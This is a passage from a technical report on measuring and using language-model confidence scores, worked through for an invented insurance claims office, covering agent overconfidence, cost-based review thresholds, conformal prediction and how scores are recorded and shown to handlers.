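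They also ran agents on two tasks. The first was to search for answers to 300 questions from HotpotQA in at most six steps. The second, ALFWorld, was to carry out chores in a simulated household in at most 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. The table compares the stated probability of task success with the actual results. The gap is the average stated probability minus the success rate among runs that reached the same point, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

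| Task and model | Success rate | ECE, all steps together | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents became more overconfident as a run went on, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps because it usually finished sooner. The ECE pooled over all steps does not show this change. For Qwen2.5-32B, isotonic regression fitted on all steps together cut the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence in late steps almost unchanged.

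Lin and colleagues compared the agent's stated probability of success with the product of its step confidences and with a small classical model that used only the number of steps taken. In ALFWorld, the step count predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, because successful runs tend to end early. The stated probability had an AUROC of 0.533 for Qwen and only 0.293 for Llama, so Llama's failing runs tended to get the higher forecasts. The multiplied confidences fell in between, at 0.732 and 0.662. Recalibration brought Llama's ECE below 0.001, but only by replacing nearly every forecast with the same value, about 0.11. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's stated probability ranked runs better than the step count did. An office therefore has to test on its own tasks whether an agent's forecast adds anything to a count of its steps.

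Multiplying step scores can give a result that is too low or too high. In ALFWorld, where an expert planner labeled each step, Qwen got all of its first 20 steps right in 62% of cases, while the product of the 20 separate accuracy rates was 49%. The product was too low because success at one step made success at the next more likely. Multiplying stated confidences can instead give a result that is too high. In another experiment, on chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the multiplied scores. In the one setting where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence in the single answers explained about ten times as much of the excess confidence as the links did.

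In ALFWorld runs labelled as containing an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the mistaken action. About six in ten of these runs later got back to where they had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because too few of their 50 steps were left.

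The long-task results come from one simulated household and two mid-sized open models, so the method of checking will carry over to an office but the exact gaps will not. Calibration should be measured separately for early and late steps, which requires enough runs that reach the late ones. Labelled runs improve calibration quickly. On HotpotQA, 25 were enough to beat the raw stated probability in about three quarters of repeated trials. They did not improve ranking, which needs a better source of confidence. The office can also shorten the chain, or check the date against the letter before the agent looks up the policy, so that an early error affects fewer steps.

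### When the model takes the answer for its own

The agents in these experiments rated their own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that having a model rate its own work is alone enough to raise its confidence score.

A chat model receives text with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so the model often had to rate an answer it would not have chosen. The table gives the average rise in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the model's turn rather than the user's.

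| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be correct, so their confidence scores should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. Without listed options, the open models' confidence was also higher for answers in their own turn, by 7.5 to 19.6 points on average. Chat models' known tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result.

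Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for the confidence there. On the MMLU questions, this lowered the open models' ECE by 0.098 to 0.261 on average. Part of that gain follows from the test's design, because three of every four answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The researchers report no AUROC, and confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike, so the change may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the request also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference.

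This difficulty is the easiest in this section to reduce. The office can try both formats on its labelled letters and choose the one with the better Brier score and AUROC. It then has to keep using that format, because a recalibration function fitted on one format will not suit the other.

### Must a calibrated model produce falsehoods?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated language model that has only been pretrained must generate false statements of a certain kind at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

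The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose a model trains on a million documents that each report one such lunch, and 200,000 of the lunches appear exactly once. By a classical estimate from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the share of training documents whose lunch appears only once, here 20%, is close to the share of future documents that will report a lunch not yet seen. About 20% of the output of a model that matches real text must therefore report lunches that were not in its training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these lunches took place, and possible false reports vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of these reports will be false.

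In its simplest form, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of falsehoods} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. With a million possible falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, the bound in the example is 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

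The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact of this kind, and all the facts in the training text are true.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text.
- The world doesn't change, and the model generates text without a prompt.

Some of these assumptions only simplify the mathematics. The third matters most. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax it, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that without its equal-frequency condition, the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The result is also weaker when people have regular habits, because a model can learn what they usually eat.

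"Calibrated" has a different meaning in this theorem. Kalai and Vempala require that the statements a model generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. They don't compare confidence scores with correctness. The lunch model meets their condition even though 19% of its statements are false. It could also attach a confidence close to 0 to each lunch that was not in its training data. Almost none of those lunches took place, so the scores would closely match how often the statements are correct, which is the kind of calibration that matters to an office.

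For the same reason, a model can say "I don't know" without contradicting the theorem. A model that abstains whenever it has not seen a fact no longer matches the frequencies in its training text, so the miscalibration term rises and the lower bound on its hallucination rate can fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. They expect training after pretraining to reduce it, while making the model somewhat less calibrated in this sense.

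More training text may not lower the bound, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays steady as the collection grows. Methods such as training a model to abstain or letting it consult a database of facts can help. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the statistical argument to models that answer prompts and search for documents, so a search tool does not guarantee correct answers.

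The theorem does not apply to the narrower task of summarizing a letter that the office gives the model. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why the model must invent anything in this case, because a checker that can compare the summary with the letter can also filter out unsupported claims. The model may still misread the letter, but the office can measure how often that happens.

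## How should confidence decide which cases a person reviews?

A confidence score is useful to the invented claims office only if it affects what happens to a letter. The office needs a threshold, the confidence above which it acts on an output without human review. The best threshold depends on the costs of an error and a review.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong date costs the office €400 on average and a handler's review costs €12. If a date is correct with probability $p$, acting on it without review has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 400$. Skipping the review is cheaper when

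$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1-\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}} = 1-\frac{12}{400} = 0.97.$$

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. Chow assigned penalties to both rejecting and misreading a character, and chose the action with the lowest expected penalty.

The fraud model needs two thresholds because its two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim costs €3,000, refusing an honest one costs €1,000, and an investigation costs €60. The office should pay without investigating if the fraud score is below 60/3,000 = 0.02. On cost alone, it should refuse without investigating if the score is above 1 − 60/1,000 = 0.94.

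These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose 1,000 dates have a score of 0.98. Reviewing them all would cost €12,000, and the office expects 20 errors costing €8,000, so skipping the reviews seems to save €4,000. But if only 90% of the dates are correct, the 100 errors cost €40,000. Underconfidence wastes money too. If 1,000 dates have a score of 0.96 but 99% of them are correct, the office spends €12,000 on reviews to avoid €4,000 of errors.

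Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If a score of 0.70 should be 0.60 and both are below the threshold, the letter goes to a handler either way. But large errors in the probabilities can make the rule perform poorly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarizes work by Fumera and others, who showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each outcome.

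### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

The threshold of 0.97 assumes that handlers never make mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of a review. If handlers get 2% of the dates wrong, a review costs 12 + 0.02 × 400 = €20, and the threshold falls to 0.95.

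A handler may also accept the model's wrong answer. If handlers miss 40% of the model's errors and make none of their own, a review prevents only 60% of the expected loss. Skipping the review is then cheaper when 0.6 × (1 − p) × 400 is below 12, so the threshold is again 0.95. How many errors handlers miss depends partly on how the office shows them the score.

*READY or Not* (2026) argues that the share of cases a system sends to people cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it does not measure what happens to those cases. The office should therefore audit a sample of the letters people review as well as the automated ones.

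Handlers may also have too little time to read every letter that scores below the threshold. Suppose 250 of a day's 1,000 letters score below 0.97, but the handlers can read only 100. They should read the letters with the highest expected loss, which is $1-p$ times the cost of an error. A letter whose date scores 0.95 has an expected loss of €250 if an error would cost €5,000. A letter whose date scores 0.60 has an expected loss of only €160 if an error would cost €400. Sorting by confidence alone would put the letter with the €160 expected loss ahead of the other.

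If every error costs the same, only the ranking matters for choosing the 100 letters, but the office can still use calibrated scores to judge whether it has enough handlers. Suppose the 100 least certain letters all score below 0.90. The office then acts without review on letters that score just above 0.90, with an expected loss of about €40 each. A review would cost €12, so hiring another handler would pay for itself.

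### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases handled without human review at a given threshold. To see every available trade-off, an office can sort its labelled outputs by confidence, lower the threshold step by step, and plot the error rate among the automated outputs against coverage. With a perfect reviewer, the cost per case at any point is

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{error rate} \times C_{\text{error}} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times C_{\text{review}}.$$

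The 300 invented dates from earlier have only two scores, so their curve has two points. Automating the 200 dates scored at 0.95 gives 67% coverage and a 10% error rate. Automating all 300 gives a 16.7% error rate. With the costs above, the first option costs €9,200 and the second €20,000. Reviewing every date costs €3,600, so the office shouldn't automate any of them.

Many offices instead set a target for the average accuracy of their automated outputs, which can hide a loss. Suppose 900 outputs are each 99.5% likely to be correct and another 100 are each 80% likely. Their average accuracy is about 97.6%, so the office could automate all 1,000 and still expect to meet a 97% target. But the weaker group alone is expected to contain 20 errors, which would cost €8,000, while reviewing that group would cost €1,200. Under the cost rule, which applies to each output separately, a handler would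 review all 100.

Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores. If the 300 dates had scores of 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.95 and 0.70, the area would be the same. But with a threshold of 0.97, the office would automate all of them instead of reviewing them all, and would pay €20,000 for errors instead of €3,600 for reviews.

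### Scoring the answer and its confidence together

Estienne and colleagues propose a family of metrics called ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems) as a replacement. If the system's stated chance of error, $1-q$, is above $\gamma$, the case goes to review and costs $\gamma$. Otherwise a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. The metric adds up this cost over all values of $\gamma$, so a system has to work well for many review costs.

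A parameter $n$ sets how much weight each review cost gets. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a very large number of possible answers, the costs for $n=0$ and $n=1$ are

$$C_0 = (1-q) - (1-c)\ln(1-q), \qquad C_1 = (1-c) + (q-c)^2.$$

The average of $C_1$ over a test is the error rate plus the Brier score. It also equals 1 minus the average RLCR reward described earlier, so training with RLCR directly lowers this metric.

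Setting $n=0$ gives more weight to review costs that are low relative to the cost of an error, as the office's is ($\gamma = 12/400 = 0.03$). The penalty for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.98 is 3.93 under $C_0$ and 1.96 under $C_1$. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Raising the 300 dates' scores to 0.99 and 0.98 increases the average $C_0$ from 0.45 to 0.71 but leaves the AURC unchanged.

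They found a similar contrast on 455 trivia questions, with answers they graded by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and the probability of the whole answer's tokens had nearly the same AURC, 0.024 and 0.025. Under ECUAS with $n=0$, stated confidence scored 0.462 and the token probability 0.272, so the token probability was a much better basis for decisions whose threshold is set from costs.

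They also warn against comparing AUROC or ECE between models that give different answers. One model may have a higher AUROC because its errors are easier to spot, which doesn't make it the better system. ECUAS avoids this problem because it also counts the errors. It is less suitable for an office that chooses its threshold by trial on labelled cases and never reads the scores as probabilities, where the error-coverage curve is enough.

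### Many answers with the same top score

A threshold can't separate outputs that have the same score. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) measured how much this matters. Beveridge is a family of open-weight models that read a document and give each of a fixed set of options a probability, then choose among them without generating text. Jothi compared two of these models with Jev, a commercial model of the same kind, and five general language models.

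The test used 10,238 answers per system to questions such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit or a request is unsafe. Jothi sorted the answers by confidence and automated as many as possible while keeping the automated answers at least 95% or 90% correct. Answers with equal confidence had to be automated together or not at all.

| System | Accuracy on all answers | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
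|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 93% | 76% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 86.0% | 90% | 69% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 77% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 71% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 74% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Super | 68.7% to 78.1% | 0% | 0% |

The five general models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. For each model, fewer than 95% of those answers were correct, so none could automate any cases at the 95% target. Two could automate more than 70% of cases at the lower target. Recalibration would not have helped at the 95% target, for the reason given earlier.

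Jothi tested their own models, partly on documents from their own generator, and the comparison favours those models in several ways. Beveridge was recalibrated after training, while the general models stated their probabilities in response to a single prompt format, with reasoning switched off or set low. The test did not include the strongest commercial models or other sources of confidence, such as sample agreement. Jothi also chose each cut-off using the same answers used to measure accuracy, so coverage on new cases may be lower. The zeros are still a serious warning to anyone planning to set a threshold on stated confidence.

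Beveridge was itself badly calibrated on some tasks. On a public set of typed questions, Large-C was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.170. Only 14.0% of its answers scored above 0.8, although 97.1% of those were correct. Pro-C was overconfident when sorting customer support requests, a subject outside its training. 98.8% of its answers scored above 0.8, and 88.3% of those were correct. Large-C was also right only 27.0% of the time when asked how late an invoice was paid. That question requires date arithmetic, as claims often do.

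### Split conformal prediction

A threshold based on costs relies on the scores being probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, gives a statistical guarantee even when the scores are not probabilities. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, produces a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the procedure and proves the guarantee.

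Suppose the invented office wants the true cause of damage to be on the list for at least 95% of letters, so the tolerated share of misses $\alpha$ is 0.05. It takes $n = 199$ labelled letters that it did not use to train or recalibrate the model, and then follows these steps:

1. For each letter, subtract the model's probability for the true cause from 1. The result is high when the model gave the true cause a low probability.
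2. Sort the 199 results from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, which is 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For a new letter, list every cause for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.88, which means a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model assigns 0.75 to a burst hose, 0.15 to a leaking roof and 0.10 to a blocked drain, the list contains the hose and the roof. The office can act on letters whose list has exactly one cause and send all others to a handler, including any with an empty list.

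The proof assumes only that the old and new letters are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 200 letters is equally likely. The new letter's result is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its lists will be longer and more letters will need review.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of lists that contain the true answer, not the share of cases handled without review. The guarantee applies to all lists together, so the error rate can be higher among those the office acts on. Suppose 600 of 1,000 letters get a single cause, 400 get two, and all 50 lists that omit the true cause are among the 600. Coverage is 95% and the guarantee holds, but 8.3% of the automated causes are wrong.

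The guarantee can also hold overall while the lists miss every case of a rare outcome. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, listing only "honest" for every claim is right 98% of the time. Singh and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with a rare outcome, including credit card fraud. At worst, the lists contained the true outcome for fewer than 1% of the rare cases.

The remedy is to run step 2 separately for each outcome, which raised the share for the rare outcome by an average of 61.7 percentage points. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method needs at least 19 labelled frauds. With fewer, it must put "fraudulent" on every list, so the office could never pay a claim automatically.

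### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. The office chooses a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ for each letter, between 0 and a maximum $B$, which must never increase as the setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. It then uses the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\Bigr) \le \alpha.$$

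The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible loss on the next letter. If the letters are exchangeable, the expected loss on that letter is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose $\lambda$ is the confidence threshold, and the loss is 1 if the office automates a wrong date and 0 otherwise. With 499 labelled letters and $\alpha = 0.02$, (errors + 1) / 500 must be at most 0.02, so the office picks the lowest threshold at which it would have automated no more than nine wrong dates. Every higher threshold also meets this limit, because raising the threshold never increases the loss.

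The resulting 2% limit is a share of all letters, so if the office automates only 40% of them, up to 5% of the automated dates may be wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats limiting the total loss over automated cases and limiting the loss per automated case as separate goals.

The error rate among automated outputs is harder to control because a stricter threshold can increase it. Suppose ten dates score above 0.90 and the only wrong one scores 0.99, so the error rate is 10%. If raising the threshold to 0.95 removes five correct dates, the error rate rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their basic method can miss its target by a wide margin when a stricter threshold can increase the loss.

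Several later methods address the problem. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers, but its theory relies on having many calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition on the loss with a stability requirement, roughly that leaving out one calibration case barely changes the outcome. *LEC* (2025) argues that methods based on upper confidence limits are valid but often too cautious, and proposes a less strict method.

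An upper limit on the error rate may be the simplest choice for the office. If the office fixes a confidence threshold in advance and finds 10 errors among 600 labelled outputs above it, the error rate above that threshold is below about 2.8%, with 95% confidence. This limit no longer holds if the office tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal guarantees, like calibration, hold on average over cases, so the lists can include the right answer less often for handwritten letters than for typed ones. The office can calibrate the two kinds separately, but that won't give it a useful guarantee for each individual letter. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide one without further assumptions about the data.

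They are also averages over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An office usually draws one set and uses it for months. With 199 letters in the set and a target of 95%, the actual share of lists that contain the true cause will usually be between 92% and 98%. If an unrepresentative set lowers that share, it stays lower for as long as the office uses the set.

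The guarantee fails when new letters differ from the calibration letters. After a flood, the office may receive letters with causes of damage and kinds of handwriting that were rare in its sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the amount by which the error rate can exceed the limit grows with the difference between old and new cases. If only the mix of letters has changed, and the office knows how much more or less common each kind has become, it can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration letters to match. If the same kind of letter now has a different chance of error, the office needs new labels and possibly a new threshold.

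A high confidence score can also mislead on an unusual case. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) notes that models can predict European Court of Human Rights cases from surface features, so they may be right for the wrong reasons. It concludes that a system must send unusual cases to a person as well as uncertain ones.

### Removing doubtful claims from generated text

A free-text summary has no short list of possible answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to such text by deleting claims until the rest is likely to be true:

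1. A language model writes an answer, and a second request splits it into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score, for example from how many of five further answers support it.
3. For each calibration question, people label the claims as true or false. The developer finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true, which is just above the highest-scoring false claim.
4. The developer sorts these cut-offs and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, as in split conformal prediction.
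5. For a new question, the software deletes every claim below the cut-off, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

The guarantee is that all the remaining claims are true with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is again an average over questions and calibration sets. An answer with no claims left counts as true.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were entirely true. The method raised the share to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and deleted only a tenth of the claims. When they repeatedly split the questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of true answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits.

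*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that, in the last step, a language model may invent new claims when it rewrites the remaining ones. Deleting claims can also leave a gap in an argument, so the method in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps only sets of claims that are coherent as well as true.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the approach on models that had reference documents. When they required high factuality, many answers came out empty or nearly so. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or the documents contained distracting material. However, small models that check whether a document supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

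Deleting doubtful claims can also create omissions that the claims office's scores do not detect. If the claim that the house had been empty for three months scores 0.4, a cut-off of 0.6 removes it, even though it may decide whether the policy pays. The office should mark doubtful claims for the handler to check instead of deleting them.

### Combining scores from different components

Each claim in the invented office passes through all three components. Suppose the language model gives the date of loss a confidence of 0.95, the rules engine logs 1.0 for its cover check, and the fraud model gives the label "honest" 0.92. The office wants one confidence score for the decision to pay.

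The average is 0.957, just below the threshold of 0.97. If the engineers split the rule check into three smaller checks that each log 1.0, the average rises to 0.974 and the office pays without review, even though the decision is no more likely to be right.

The product is 0.874, and it would stay the same if the engineers split the rule. But as with an agent's steps, multiplying assumes that the errors are independent. It also assumes that the rule's 1.0 is correct, although the rule may misstate the policy.

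Using the product also assumes that every error changes the decision, but a slightly wrong date often does not. If the date is wrong in 5% of claims and only one wrong date in ten changes the outcome, the date causes a wrong decision in 0.5% of claims. Selecting cases by the product would therefore send many sound decisions to handlers. It would also miss some risky ones. A date with a score of 0.99 still deserves a check if it falls one day after the policy began, because a small error could change the decision.

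The office should calibrate its confidence in the final decision as a whole. It can use random audits, like those for the rules engine, to label whole decisions as correct or incorrect. It can then fit a small classical model to these labels, with inputs such as the date's score, the fraud score, the rule that applied and the number of days to the nearest policy boundary. It should check this model's calibration on separate claims before applying the cost threshold to its output.

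Jothi's Beveridge-Large-C does something similar inside a single model. A rules engine compares amounts and dates, and the model learns how much weight to give the result. In Jothi's worked example, the model alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, the engine's comparison supports "yes", and the combined output is 0.85 instead of 1.0. Jothi then recalibrates this output. When Jothi switched off the engine's results, accuracy on the document test fell from 93.0% to 75.6% and ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.067.

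Calibrating the whole decision takes many labels. To measure an accuracy near 97% to within one percentage point, the office needs about 1,100 labelled decisions with scores close to the threshold. If it has fewer, it can sort claims into a few broad groups, such as typed letters with a date well inside the policy year, and automate only the groups where the upper limit on the error rate is low enough. It should keep the component scores either way, because handlers can use them to decide which part of a claim to check first.

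## What should be reported about confidence, and how do people read it?

The decision record should show what each component did, because a claimant who disputes the decision, or a handler who reviews it months later, will need to know.

In the earlier example from the invented claims office, the language model mistook the date of a letter (3 May) for the date a pipe burst (28 April). The policy began on 1 May, so the rules engine wrongly output "covered". The table shows the record before anyone reviews the claim.

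| | Language model | Rules engine | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Date of loss: 3 May | Covered | Fraud score: 0.08 |
| Meaning of the score | Probability that the date is right: 0.90 | No probability | Probability of fraud |
| Source of the score | Stated confidence of 0.95, recalibrated | None | Raw score of 0.81, recalibrated |
| Version | Exact model version, prompt 12, recalibration function 4 | Rule 14, version 3 | Fraud model 5, recalibration function 2 |
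| Inputs | Claimant's letter, line 1 | Date of loss from the language model, start date from the policy database | Claim form and claims history |
| Calibration cases | 300 letters drawn at random in February | None | 4,000 home claims drawn at random in 2025 |
| Latest test | 178 of 200 dates with this score were right (84% to 93%) | 300 decisions repeated from correct facts, no errors (error rate below 1%) | 70 of 900 claims with similar scores were fraudulent (6% to 10%) |
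| Next step | Handler checks the date, because 0.90 is below 0.97 | Run again if the date changes | Investigator checks the claim, because 0.08 is above 0.02 |

The office can use the version numbers to find every decision that used an outdated recalibration function, just as it can find every decision that used a faulty rule. The inputs show that "covered" depends on a date that has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

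The handler reads the letter, changes the date to 28 April and runs the rule again, which now gives "not covered". The office should keep the original entries when it adds the correction, because the correction also labels the original date as incorrect. It should also record what the handler saw on the screen, since the display can affect the review.

If all three components reported their values in one shared field called "confidence", a high value could mean that the date is probably right, that a rule's conditions were met, or that the claimant may be committing fraud. For this claim, the field would contain 0.90 for the date, 1.0 for the rule and 0.08 for fraud. A search for doubtful outputs below 0.95 would return the date but not the wrong cover decision that depends on it.

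A shared field also hides changes over time. If the office switches from stated confidence to token confidence, the field keeps its name but contains a different quantity. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to specify which source they test, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Separate fields such as "probability that the date is right" and "probability of fraud" avoid both problems.

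### Reporting on the whole system

To check whether the scores are reliable in general, the office needs a reliability table based on a random sample of labelled cases, because a single record can't show this. The table below covers 2,000 invented letters. Its 95% intervals give the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Score for the date | Letters | Average score | Dates correct | 95% interval | Who handles them |
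|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 or higher | 1,000 | 0.98 | 98.2% | 97% to 99% | Software alone |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 500 | 0.94 | 93.0% | 90% to 95% | Handler |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 400 | 0.82 | 81.0% | 77% to 85% | Handler |
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 0.55 | 60.0% | 50% to 69% | Handler |

The scores match the frequencies well. Coverage is 50%, and 1.8% of the automated dates are wrong, which is below the 3% error rate at which automation stops being worthwhile under the costs given earlier.

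Results by group can change this conclusion. Suppose 900 of the automated letters were typed and 100 were handwritten, with nine wrong dates in each group. The error rate is 1% for typed letters but 9% (interval 5% to 16%) for handwritten ones. The office should therefore send all handwritten letters to a handler, even those with high scores.

The report should also include errors that remain after review. The 1,000 letters that went to handlers contained 151 wrong dates. If handlers missed 40% of them, about 60 errors would remain, compared with 18 among the automated letters. The audit of reviewed letters recommended earlier can measure how many errors remain, as long as the second handler doesn't see the first handler's result.

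### A checklist for language model scores

A reliability table is hard to interpret unless readers know how the scores were obtained. Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much the prompt affects token confidence, and they turned their results into a nine-item checklist for comparing token confidence with stated confidence. The table applies the checklist to the dates in the claims office.

| Item | What to report |
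|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and settings that produced the date |
| Scored answer | That the score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own date |
| Scoring context | The full text in front of the date when the office reads its token probabilities, and where the answer begins |
| Token aggregation | How the office combines the probabilities of several tokens |
| Correctness rule | What counts as right, such as the exact day, and the answer format |
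| Metrics | A measure of ranking, such as AUROC, next to ECE |
| Estimator | The method and bins used for ECE |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference between two sources of confidence, with no winner named if an interval includes zero |
| Supplied answers | The origin and exact wording of any date that the model rates but did not write |

The second item matters because benchmarks come with reference answers, which are easy to score by mistake in place of the model's own answers. Kim and Kang found that, after the full prompt, average token confidence was 0.458 lower for the reference answer than for the model's own.

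The last item affects thresholds. After a given prompt, a model's token confidence was on average 0.187 higher for the answer it had produced from that prompt than for an answer it had produced from a differently worded one. A threshold that suits dates the model extracts will therefore not suit dates that claimants type into a web form. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating such checks on answers from the same source as the answers being checked.

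The checklist was designed for research, so the office should add the period and population of the test, coverage, results by group and errors after review.

### Numbers, bands and words

The record should give confidence as a number, because the office can't compare a word such as "likely" with a threshold of 0.97 or check it against a frequency. Numbers are less suitable for a handler's screen. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities. A score of 0.90 also looks more precise than it is if the test results behind it are compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 84% to 93%. Writing it as "about 9 in 10 dates with this score were right" makes clear what the number counts.

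Bands such as high, medium and low avoid false precision and can correspond directly to actions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which displays with ordered categories helped people judge when to use a model. But bands hide differences within them. If "high" starts at 0.90, it includes dates that the office should accept and dates that a handler should check. Bands also treat 0.969 and 0.971 differently if a boundary falls between them, although no realistic test could tell them apart. Readers have to guess what "high" means unless its range is published.

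Confidence expressed in words fits naturally into a generated answer, and Kim and colleagues note that people often find words more intuitive than numbers. However, small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large differences are informative.

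The office can combine the formats by storing the number and showing the handler an action with a frequency, such as "Check the date. About 9 in 10 dates with this score were right." Ordinary software should choose this text based on the recalibrated score, because if the language model chose its own words, their meaning could change with every new version.

### What readers infer from an answer

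Readers who see no confidence score have to judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each of 301 participants saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

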